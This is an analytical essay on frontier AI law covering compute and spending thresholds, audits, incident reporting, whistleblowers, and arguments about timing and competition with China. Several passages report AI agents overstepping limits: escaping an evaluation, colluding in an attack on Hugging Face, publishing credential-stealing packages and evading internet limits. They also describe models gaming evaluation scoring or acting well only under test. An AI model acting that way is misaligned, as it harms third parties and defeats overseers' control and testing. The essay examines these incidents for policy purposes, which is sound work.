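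In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1 outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding, and that its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many of them though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. By then, training after pretraining had grown from about 1 percent of a model's computation to an estimated 10 to 20 percent.

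SB 53 counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but reinforcement learning can add more capability per operation than pretraining does, so the threshold no longer corresponds to a particular level of ability. Models like o1 also do better when they use more computation on each question, and SB 53 does not count that computation. With an open-weight model, the user decides how much to use, long after the developer has counted the training operations.

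Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", causes a similar problem. Curl argues that regulators may need to add the teacher's computation to the student's. But the student's developer may not know how much computation the teacher used, especially if another company trained the teacher. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise other questions about what to count, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to generate synthetic data. Officials in different states could answer these questions differently, so one state's law could cover a model that another state's almost identical law does not.

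A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. An analysis cited on JD Supra projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The EU's lower threshold may cover too many sooner. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Without an update, open-weight developers could lose their exemption for models well behind the frontier. They can try to persuade the Commission that a model poses no systemic risk, but they must prepare a separate case for each one.

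Caputo also considers what might happen if pretraining stopped producing large gains. Leading companies would need fewer chips for pretraining, computing would get cheaper, and many more developers could reach the same "pretraining frontier". Regulators would then have to oversee all of them with tools designed for a handful of companies. Caputo made this conditional forecast in early 2025 and acknowledged that a new scarce resource, such as chips for running models, could keep the industry concentrated.

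Regulators have found no property of models that is obviously better to measure than computation. They could base coverage directly on dangerous capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers would then have a reason not to look for them. Measuring computation avoids this problem because it doesn't require finding out what a model can do.

### Regulating companies instead of models

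Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that covers companies based on their size and activities. Their sample text would apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company above that line would have duties for all its AI work, including how it protects secret algorithms and uses models internally, and training a smaller model would not exempt it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with financial regulation, where products change quickly and an institution can make a safe product risky by managing it poorly.

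Academic and most open-weight developers would benefit from a simple boundary far above their budgets. A university would not have to count training operations, and a start-up could fine-tune any model without asking how it was trained. Researchers at a covered company would have less freedom than under SB 53, because duties could extend to their work on small models.

Companies could try to avoid coverage by dividing their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this with existing rules that treat related companies as one, particularly because so few companies spend this much. A more serious weakness of a spending threshold is that a developer below it could produce a dangerous model. If a company that spends $200 million a year released such a model as open weights, nobody could recall the copies, and the law would never have applied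 to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to dangerous models from behind the frontier.

A spending threshold also needs a definition of which spending counts. A company might classify the same chips as equipment for research or for serving customers, and outsiders cannot easily check its accounts. Legislators can lower the threshold to cover more developers, but this makes the rule somewhat less simple. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill with much lower thresholds. A developer would have duties under that bill once its yearly spending reached $100 million, if it had spent at least $5 million on one model.

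The FRONTIER Act combines a compute threshold with revenue and spending tests, which matter only for developers that also pass the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such combinations a sensible intermediate step. But a company that spends billions on reinforcement learning and on running its models could still avoid coverage by keeping each model's training below the compute threshold.

### What developers have done so far

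There is little public evidence that coverage rules have changed which models developers build or release. SB 53 and the EU's fines took effect only in 2026, and developers may have responded without saying so.

The EU's main threshold has clearly not stopped companies from training larger models, since Epoch estimated in May 2026 that about eighteen models exceeded it. Epoch's estimates are less informative about California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of models just below that threshold would suggest avoidance, but outsiders' estimates are too rough to show one. Companies also had technical reasons to shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI released o1 a year before California passed SB 53.

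Meta made the clearest change in how it releases models, but compute thresholds do not explain it. Its licence for Llama 4, published in April 2025, did not give people and companies based in the European Union the right to use the models. Meta had introduced similar restrictions in 2024, during a dispute with European regulators over training on personal data. PPC Land reports that Meta later refused to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but a company that refuses still has its duties under the Act.

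Moving a laboratory would do less to avoid these laws than some opponents suggested. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention where training takes place. The EU rules apply when a company places a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so a company that wants to avoid them has to withhold the model from Europe. European researchers could therefore lose access to a model even if its developer never considered moving.

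## How audit, testing and disclosure duties affect safety research

The companies above the thresholds do much of the safety research on frontier models, and outsiders can study a model before its release only if its developer lets them. Legal duties on these companies can therefore change the research directly. A duty to test or report something gives a company a reason to hire people with the relevant skills, and it may give outsiders data they would not otherwise see. It can also take people away from work that no law requires.

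Frontier AI laws rarely specify the expertise a company needs. The table infers it from the tasks involved.

| Duty | People needed | Research likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Lawyers; specialists who can work out how someone might misuse a model | Defining dangerous levels of capability |
| Model evaluation | Engineers who can draw out a model's abilities; biologists and cybersecurity experts | Capability tests; containing models during tests |
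| Incident reports | Engineers who monitor models and investigate failures; government analysts | Detecting and stopping misbehaviour |
| Outside audit | Compliance auditors; safety researchers willing to check other people's work | Standards for evaluation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employment lawyers; officials who can understand a technical disclosure | Work whose results a company has ignored |
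| Access for outside testers | Independent evaluators; company staff to arrange access | Repeating and checking companies' results |

### What researchers learn from frameworks

A developer's framework sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a July 2025 draft of the law, says legislators wanted developers to publish these thresholds so that outside experts could test a model against them and check the developer's account.

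The analysis quotes two disclosures that companies had already made voluntarily. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Disclosures like these help security researchers decide which dangers to study next.

According to the National Law Review, only California's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its published framework, because the state's SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

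The accusation does not prove a breach, but it shows how outsiders can use a framework to hold a company to its commitments. OpenAI had already published a framework voluntarily, so SB 53 mainly added the penalty.

That penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose a company commits to delaying any model that scores above 20 percent on a named test of biological knowledge. Researchers can learn from that commitment, and a court can easily tell whether the company kept it. Researchers learn almost nothing from a promise to "consider all relevant evidence", but that promise is much safer for the company.

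### Testing models at their most capable

The EU requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Its voluntary Code of Practice expects companies to report results for a "fully elicited" model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. To fully elicit a model's abilities, testers may give it extra training or better tools, so that a poor result reflects a real limit rather than a lack of effort.

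A duty to test models gives companies a reason to fund research on elicitation, but some of that research also helps them build more capable models. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that testers often improve a system at the task they are testing, and that developers can learn from how the testers did it.

Testing models for dangerous abilities is also risky. The July break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had lowered their safeguards. A law that requires more of these tests increases the need for people who can contain a model. But after July, OpenAI had strong reasons to improve containment whatever the law required.

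California's law is weaker on testing. Large developers decide which assessments to conduct for their summaries of risk from internal use. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing this risk less thoroughly.

### What companies researched before the laws took effect

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into research areas and asked whether reputation, regulation or usefulness gave companies a reason to work on each area. Their judgments about regulation were qualitative and appear in brief form in the table.

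| Research area | Papers | Did regulation give companies a reason to pursue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 | Somewhat: it helps prevent illegal output |
| Interpretability | 19 | Mixed: it could help companies explain decisions, but also bring stricter rules sooner |
| Robustness in unfamiliar situations | 10 | Yes, in fields such as surgery and driverless cars |
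| Safety evaluations | 9 | Yes: governments increasingly required them |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 | Little, apart from liability for accidents |
| Honesty | 3 | Little in the near future |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Little until the methods work |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Somewhat: it could also help with privacy law |
| Models deliberately built to misbehave, for study | 1 | It gave them a reason to avoid it |
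| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Little: responsibility for failures is unclear |

They also found no papers on controlling models that may be working against their developers.

Safety evaluations had the most direct legal support, but only 9 papers covered them, compared with 31 on human feedback, so regulation does not explain the pattern well. Human feedback also makes chatbots much more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to pay for it.

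Law can discourage safety research. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception may produce evidence that leads to new regulation. If one of its products later causes harm, a court may also be more likely to find the company negligent because it knew about the danger. Delaney and colleagues expected this kind of research to remain neglected without outside funding, along with work on safety by design and interactions between AI systems.

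The review counted only published papers, and companies have good reasons to keep some work secret. A paper on how to resist attacks, for example, could help the attackers. The data also come from before any current frontier AI laws applied.

The 2026 study that found a shift away from interpretability covers more recent papers, up to 2025. Frontier AI laws would encourage the topics that grew, such as defending and constraining models, but those laws had barely begun to apply by then. Companies may have anticipated the laws, though the spread of chatbots is a simpler explanation for most of the shift.

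The Hugging Face incident made interactions between AI systems an urgent subject. It involved roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, and about 700 of them joined the attack. If companies now publish more on how agents cooperate, the incident will probably be a bigger reason than any statute.

### When effort follows the test

A legislature can require only what developers know how to do, so legal duties tend to favour established methods. China's 2023 draft rules required generative AI output to be "true and accurate", but regulators removed that wording from the final version. Delaney and colleagues think the regulators probably realized that no company could comply. An official can ask for the result of a standard evaluation far more easily than for progress on an unproven way to build safe systems.

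This could do harm because the established tests can miss dangerous behaviour. Evaluators mostly look for such behaviour and treat a failure to find it as evidence of safety. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one situation out of 10,000. An evaluator who tests 1,000 situations at random has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The evaluator would need about 30,000 random tests to have a 95 percent chance of finding the problem.

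More tests would not help if the model could recognize them. Volkswagen built cars that produced fewer emissions during official tests than on the road, and Delaney and colleagues warn that an advanced AI system might similarly behave well only during tests. Research on whether models do this could matter more than running many more routine tests, but a company would get no credit for it in an audit that covers only routine tests.

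Companies also help design the tests. They know their systems best, but they benefit from tests that look rigorous and are easy to pass. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this, because a company may prefer evaluators who set easier tests. Delaney and colleagues therefore suggest that governments and philanthropists fund evaluation research even when companies already fund it.

### Creating a profession of AI auditors

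California legislators expected an audit requirement to create an auditing profession. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said would give the market four years to prepare. The committee argued that government should encourage new markets that serve the public when ordinary demand does not support them.

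The draft would have required an auditor to have at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in the safety of these models. Auditors would have checked whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too vague to check. The second check would have discouraged companies from making empty promises. Developers would have had to give auditors any material they reasonably needed.

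People who commented on a draft of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in March 2025 described the field as immature. They said it lacked standards and a broader science of measurement, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. A four-year delay would have given researchers time to work on standards and measurement, while the draft's access rule dealt with the access problem.

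However, people train for a new profession only if they expect the work to exist. When California's legislature dropped its audit requirement, anyone who had started preparing for the audits lost the legal guarantee of demand. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, so auditors have about two years to prepare, half as long as California had planned.

The FRONTIER Act would create similar work for its annual auditors, but its licensed verification organizations would have to judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. That requires reliable measures of benefit and risk, which researchers still lack. A licence can show that an organization is independent and employs qualified people, but it cannot supply those measures. If the government issues licences before researchers have developed the measures, verifiers may all adopt the same inadequate method.

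The auditing profession could also be very small. Suppose five developers each pay $2 million a year for an audit. The total of $10 million would support about 40 people at $250,000 each, with nothing left for offices or computing. An auditor with two of the five clients would lose half its income if one left, so it would have a strong reason not to offend either. California's draft capped the penalty for an auditor at $10,000, far less than the $2 million a year it would lose if a client left.

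Audits might not give other researchers much data either. Under the draft, each auditor would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary, and the public would have seen only a yearly report that combined these summaries without naming the companies.

Illinois's audits have not begun, so no state law requires outside audits of frontier developers in 2026. In the White House accord, the companies promised to use external auditors, who could gain experience before 2028, but the companies can withdraw that promise at any time.

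### Incident reports as research data

Incident reports could show researchers how models fail outside ordinary tests. That depends on which incidents companies must report and how much they must explain.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the European AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code. OpenAI's agents had flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

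Unclear law may explain part of the difference. The AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Its drafters wrote this definition for finished AI systems. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a cyberattack that damages only data might not count. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds companies or courts.

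It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 while the incident was under way, also took part, which gave the company a clearer reason to report. If a future incident involves only internal models, a company could argue that it has no duty to tell the AI Office.

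California's law would often miss incidents like these because most of its reporting categories require physical harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer must judge this itself and could be too lenient.

When California requires an incident report, the developer has to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A researcher trying to prevent a similar failure would also want to know what instructions the model had, what it did, and which safeguards failed. The state cannot pass the report to other developers that might have the same weakness, and the public sees only combined information from these reports once a year.

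The Hugging Face breach has since led California to reconsider its rules. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that companies report events such as a model circumventing its developer's controls, even if no one is harmed. It also recommends giving the state power to investigate incidents and requiring companies to maintain reasonable methods of detecting them. Without a duty to detect incidents, a broader definition would give companies a reason not to look for them.

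Companies might also report more incidents if they had less to fear from doing so. Aviation regulators protect people who report safety problems from some penalties, and the Institute suggests that the AI Office could adopt a milder version by treating companies as acting in good faith if they report all their incidents. More reports would help researchers only if regulators shared the technical details, at least with people who could protect sensitive information.

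### Protection for employees and outside testers

Company researchers may discover a danger that their managers would prefer to ignore. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch explain that the law protects all employees who report that their company has violated it or misled people about catastrophic risk. But if the company has broken no rule, only employees responsible for critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk. An interpretability researcher outside that group who found signs of a dangerous hidden ability could therefore be taking a legal risk by reporting it.

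Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, according to a separate National Law Review article. Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) explains that employees who suffer retaliation can sue but can win only an injunction and their legal fees. An order to stop the retaliation may not help much if a researcher has already lost a career in a small industry.

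Officials must also understand what they hear. Ganz and Koch cite a survey in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, and Koch founded the organization that ran the survey, so it is weak evidence about lab employees in general. California's Attorney General, however, has announced plans to hire an AI expert. Ganz and Koch attribute these plans to SB 53, and this is one of the clearer cases of the law creating a technical job.

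Outside evaluators have less protection. The July 2025 draft would have barred large developers from using contracts to stop evaluators from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, but legislators removed that protection late in the process. Ganz and Koch warn that companies can use nondisclosure agreements to keep evaluators quiet. An evaluator bound by such an agreement may be able to report a serious problem only to the company that wants to release the model.

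The draft would also have required developers to publish how much pre-release access an evaluator had, whether the evaluator was independent, and what limits they had placed on its findings. A reader could then have distinguished a month of unrestricted testing from a two-day test whose results the company controlled.

People who test models without an invitation face the same federal laws that have long worried security researchers, and a California statute could not have removed that legal risk. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research may not protect them either, because someone who tests whether a model gives dangerous biological advice may not fit the usual idea of a security researcher.

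SB 53 does more to give outsiders computing power, by starting plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. In the July draft, the programme depended on funding from the legislature. A cluster could let university researchers run larger experiments on open-weight models, but it would not let them examine a model that a company keeps secret.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

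A safety duty on one company can lead another to do less. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer first chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can then make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product:

Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

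Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here β₀ is the level of safety the developer reaches and β₁ is the final level. The revenue from each unit of safety is r, and δ is the developer's share of it. The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. Because the formulas square each company's contribution, each additional unit of safety costs a company more than the last.

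Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer reaches a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25. Raising safety further would cost either company more than it would earn.

Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it had already reached, but sets no minimum for the developer. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the specialist will do the work needed to stay in business. The developer earns more than before, and the product becomes less safe.

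| Safety floor | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor on the specialist backfires when it is below the level of safety the companies would have reached anyway and the developer earns more by letting the specialist just meet it. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Below 0.375, the developer keeps to its original plan. The paper proves that, with costs of this form, some floor will backfire whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. In another example, with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and reduced the total safety of all three.

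Floors on both companies can make the product safer and raise both profits, as the last row shows. The companies could not rely on a private promise to reach these levels, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by continuing to 1. A law that binds both companies prevents this, which may be one reason some developers ask for regulation.

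The model assumes that customers pay for safety, that everyone can measure it, and that the government strictly enforces the floor. These assumptions fit a medical chatbot that must give accurate advice better than they fit catastrophic risk. If a developer would have spent nothing on preventing a catastrophe, a safety floor for specialists cannot cause it to spend less.

Frontier AI laws mostly put duties on the general-purpose developer, so they avoid the arrangement that backfires in the model. Congress could create that arrangement by preempting state rules on building AI models, leaving states free to regulate their use, and putting only weak duties on developers. The developer might then cut research on the safety of the underlying model, and specialists could not easily replace that work because they do not control how the developer trains the model.

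## The arguments for legislating now and for waiting

Legislators who accept that a frontier AI law can redirect research, for better or worse, still have to decide whether to pass one now. Some disputes about timing are over facts, such as what an audit costs, and better data could settle them. Others depend on predictions about how AI systems or rival countries will behave, or on values, such as how much economic growth a society should give up to make a catastrophe less likely. Supporters of early laws usually accept that a bad law can do harm, and many opponents would accept some rules eventually.

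### Whether the danger is serious enough

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could argue that nobody had seen a frontier model cause the kind of harm the bill's supporters feared. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told Governor Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. It also quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted new rules only once people understood AI's "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. By that test, a chatbot that repeats a dangerous recipe from a library book adds little risk.

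The evidence has grown since then. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in their own field. Anthropic had already added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But these findings came from tests, and anyone making a biological weapon would still need materials and laboratory skill.

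In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). These incidents partly meet Casado's test. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that their developer had not authorized, which is different from the break-ins that criminals carry out every day.

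They are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI had also lowered its models' safeguards for that evaluation, so the attack does not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

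People who would rather wait reply that companies and existing law can handle such incidents. OpenAI did respond, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks. However, the Press Trust of India reported that another OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training about a month after that announcement. OpenAI failed to contain this agent even though it had strong reason to do so by then.

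Existing law has gaps too. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional break-ins, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company intended its agents to attack someone. Victims could sue for negligence instead, but Bommasani and colleagues call litigation reactive and piecemeal, and it can be slow. Researchers had strong evidence by the 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer, but the largest American tobacco companies did not reach their main settlement with the states until 1998, when they agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Lawsuits can be that expensive for an industry, but a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of being sued is least useful against the largest disasters.

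OpenAI's records can largely show what the agents did, but whether similar failures will one day kill people is a prediction. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts looking at the same partial evidence expect society-scale harm anywhere from a few months to several decades from now. A legislator who expects such harm to be decades away might reasonably oppose a law that can halt training but still want companies to report incidents, because the reports would show whether the danger was growing.

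### What society loses by regulating

The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that governments can deal with problems as they appear. He made an exception for cases where there is convincing evidence that an invention will cause serious harm. Supporters of frontier AI laws think catastrophic risk falls within that exception, so they could accept his argument for most other software.

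Levine (2025), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a similar argument about AI in *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation*. Legislators can see what a rule costs to administer but not the drug or disaster-warning system it prevented, so he thinks they give too little weight to lost inventions. In his view, the problem is worse with AI because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and a rule that slows its spread slows many industries at once.

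Levine's main evidence is a comparison with the European Union, where governments more often require companies to prevent foreseeable harms. Of the world's 50 largest technology companies, 36 are American and only 3 are European. In 2023, American start-ups attracted 165 percent more venture capital than European ones. But the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, so the Act cannot have caused that gap. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes most of Europe's disadvantage to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

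Abiri also argues that good regulation can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent, and companies that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The regulator chooses who takes part, however, and may choose the most promising companies, which weakens this evidence. Levine also recommends sandboxes, because they relax the usual rules. Abiri concedes that heavy rules can do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

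A better argument for early frontier AI laws is that they could make safety work commercially worthwhile. A company that spends six months making a model safer may lose customers to a rival that does not. If the law requires the same work of both, the careful company is no longer at a disadvantage, and its rival has a reason to hire safety researchers. Customers might also trust AI more. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited, though the survey does not show that a frontier AI law would change anyone's mind. Some business leaders do want strict rules. Lau and colleagues report that one group of them, Leadership Now Project, has called for compulsory incident reporting and for government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

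The cost of a law depends largely on whether it adds paperwork or delay. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $50 billion a year, and that five developers each spend $10 million a year on compliance. Compliance would cost $50 million a year in total, a thousandth of the benefits. But if the government suspended the model for 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, society would lose about $6 billion. To justify that loss, the suspension would have to reduce the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points, and nobody can measure a change that small.

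By this reasoning, Levine's argument is weak against SB 53, which requires no approval before a developer releases a model. It is much stronger against a power to suspend models, or against laws like Colorado's original AI Act, which covered many ordinary uses of AI. Legislators can settle the dispute over compliance costs by collecting figures from companies, but they cannot count the inventions that a law prevented and have to decide how much weight to give that loss without measuring it.

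### Competition with China

If American law slows American developers, Chinese ones may overtake them. This worry is greatest for people who think very capable AI would let one country dominate all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

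*Against racing to AGI* opposes this view but first presents its reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma. If neither country races to build such AI, each gets a result worth 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, each country does better by racing, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

The paper replies that racing also makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone, including the winner. Developers in a hurry could lose control of a system, or a country that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. The table adds this risk to the paper's numbers by subtracting 1.5 from both countries' results for each country that races. The 1.5 is only illustrative, since the paper uses its numbers to rank the outcomes, not to measure them.

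| | Results for A and B without shared risk | Results for A and B with shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Only A races | 4 and 0 | 2.5 and −1.5 |
| Only B races | 0 and 4 | −1.5 and 2.5 |
| Both race | 2 and 2 | −1 and −1 |

With the shared risk, a country does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does best to race if its rival races. If racing lowered both results by less than 1, each country would always gain by racing, and if it lowered them by more than 2, neither ever would. Between those values, a government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may make sense against a country that is certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible and argues that cooperation and deterrence can change a rival's plans.

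Abiri argues that deregulation creates lasting danger in return for a lead of only a few months. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024.

These figures are old for this field, and they probably exaggerate how far China caught up. When two models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores shrinks, even if one remains much better at harder work. A short lead could also matter a great deal if AI systems began to speed up AI research, because the leader might then widen it. If rivals can copy new abilities within months, a law that keeps American developers from releasing a dangerous model may only delay its appearance elsewhere.

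Chinese developers do face rules, though. Abiri reports that under the 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while it underwent a security assessment. Regulators cleared later models within weeks once companies had standardized their paperwork. But these rules reflect the government's interest in controlling what people read, so they are not good evidence that China would slow its most advanced research to prevent a catastrophe.

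For a legislator, the main question is how much a law would slow developers down. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents, as SB 53 requires, should make very little difference to a race between countries. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make a great difference, because it would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Both sides in this dispute rely on predictions about China's plans and about what very capable AI could do. They may also fear different outcomes. Someone who worries more about an authoritarian government with powerful AI than about AI that escapes human control will accept more risk to stay ahead, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

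### Whether rules protect large companies or restrain them

Large companies can use regulation to keep competitors out. Levine expects this to happen most with audits and impact assessments, because large companies already have the lawyers and compliance staff to handle them. A $2 million audit would take 0.4 percent of annual revenue from a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.02 percent from one that brings in $10 billion. He says the EU's privacy law has been hard on start-ups for the same reason. He also says large companies have the lobbyists to influence what such laws require.

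Frontier AI laws reduce the burden on smaller developers by exempting them or giving them lighter duties. The company most likely to suffer is one that has just crossed a threshold and has to pay for the same audit as a much richer rival. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, so they probably did not expect it to protect them from competition.

Developers have since become more willing to ask for rules. In March 2025, according to Abiri, OpenAI told the White House that even modest compliance requirements could undermine national security. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, the company called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide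 coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same.

These proposals could also serve the companies' interests. A slower pace helps whoever is ahead, and an agreement between competitors to hold back new products can look like a cartel. A national law could free developers from stricter state laws. After an embarrassing attack, a company may hope that asking for regulation will make officials and courts more lenient. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which has been trying to catch up, implied that the industry did not need to slow down. But self-interest does not fully explain these positions, because Elon Musk, who also competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed Amodei's essay.

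A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its requests are. OpenAI's training pauses were expensive, which suggests that the company took the danger seriously. Its support for a national law would be more convincing if it also backed terms that burden it more than its rivals, such as heavier duties for the largest developers. But a rule can benefit both the public and the company that proposed it, so a selfish motive is a reason to read the text closely, not to reject it.

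Companies can also gain influence through "information capture", which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes as regulated companies gaining control over officials' decisions by supplying large amounts of highly technical information. Frontier AI regulation is especially vulnerable to this because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. Disclosure duties and outside evaluators would give officials other sources of information, and could weaken the largest companies' influence even if compliance cost those companies very little.

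Whether these laws will reduce competition is mostly a question of fact. Legislators could count how many new companies start training frontier models and how many give up or sell to a larger rival, but the first state laws are too recent for those numbers to mean much.

### State or federal law

Technology companies object most strongly to having to follow many different laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), warned at a panel in December that states could define AI products differently, and that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. Levine adds that a large state can in effect regulate the others, because companies design their products for its market, and that many states lack the technical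 staff to enforce their laws.

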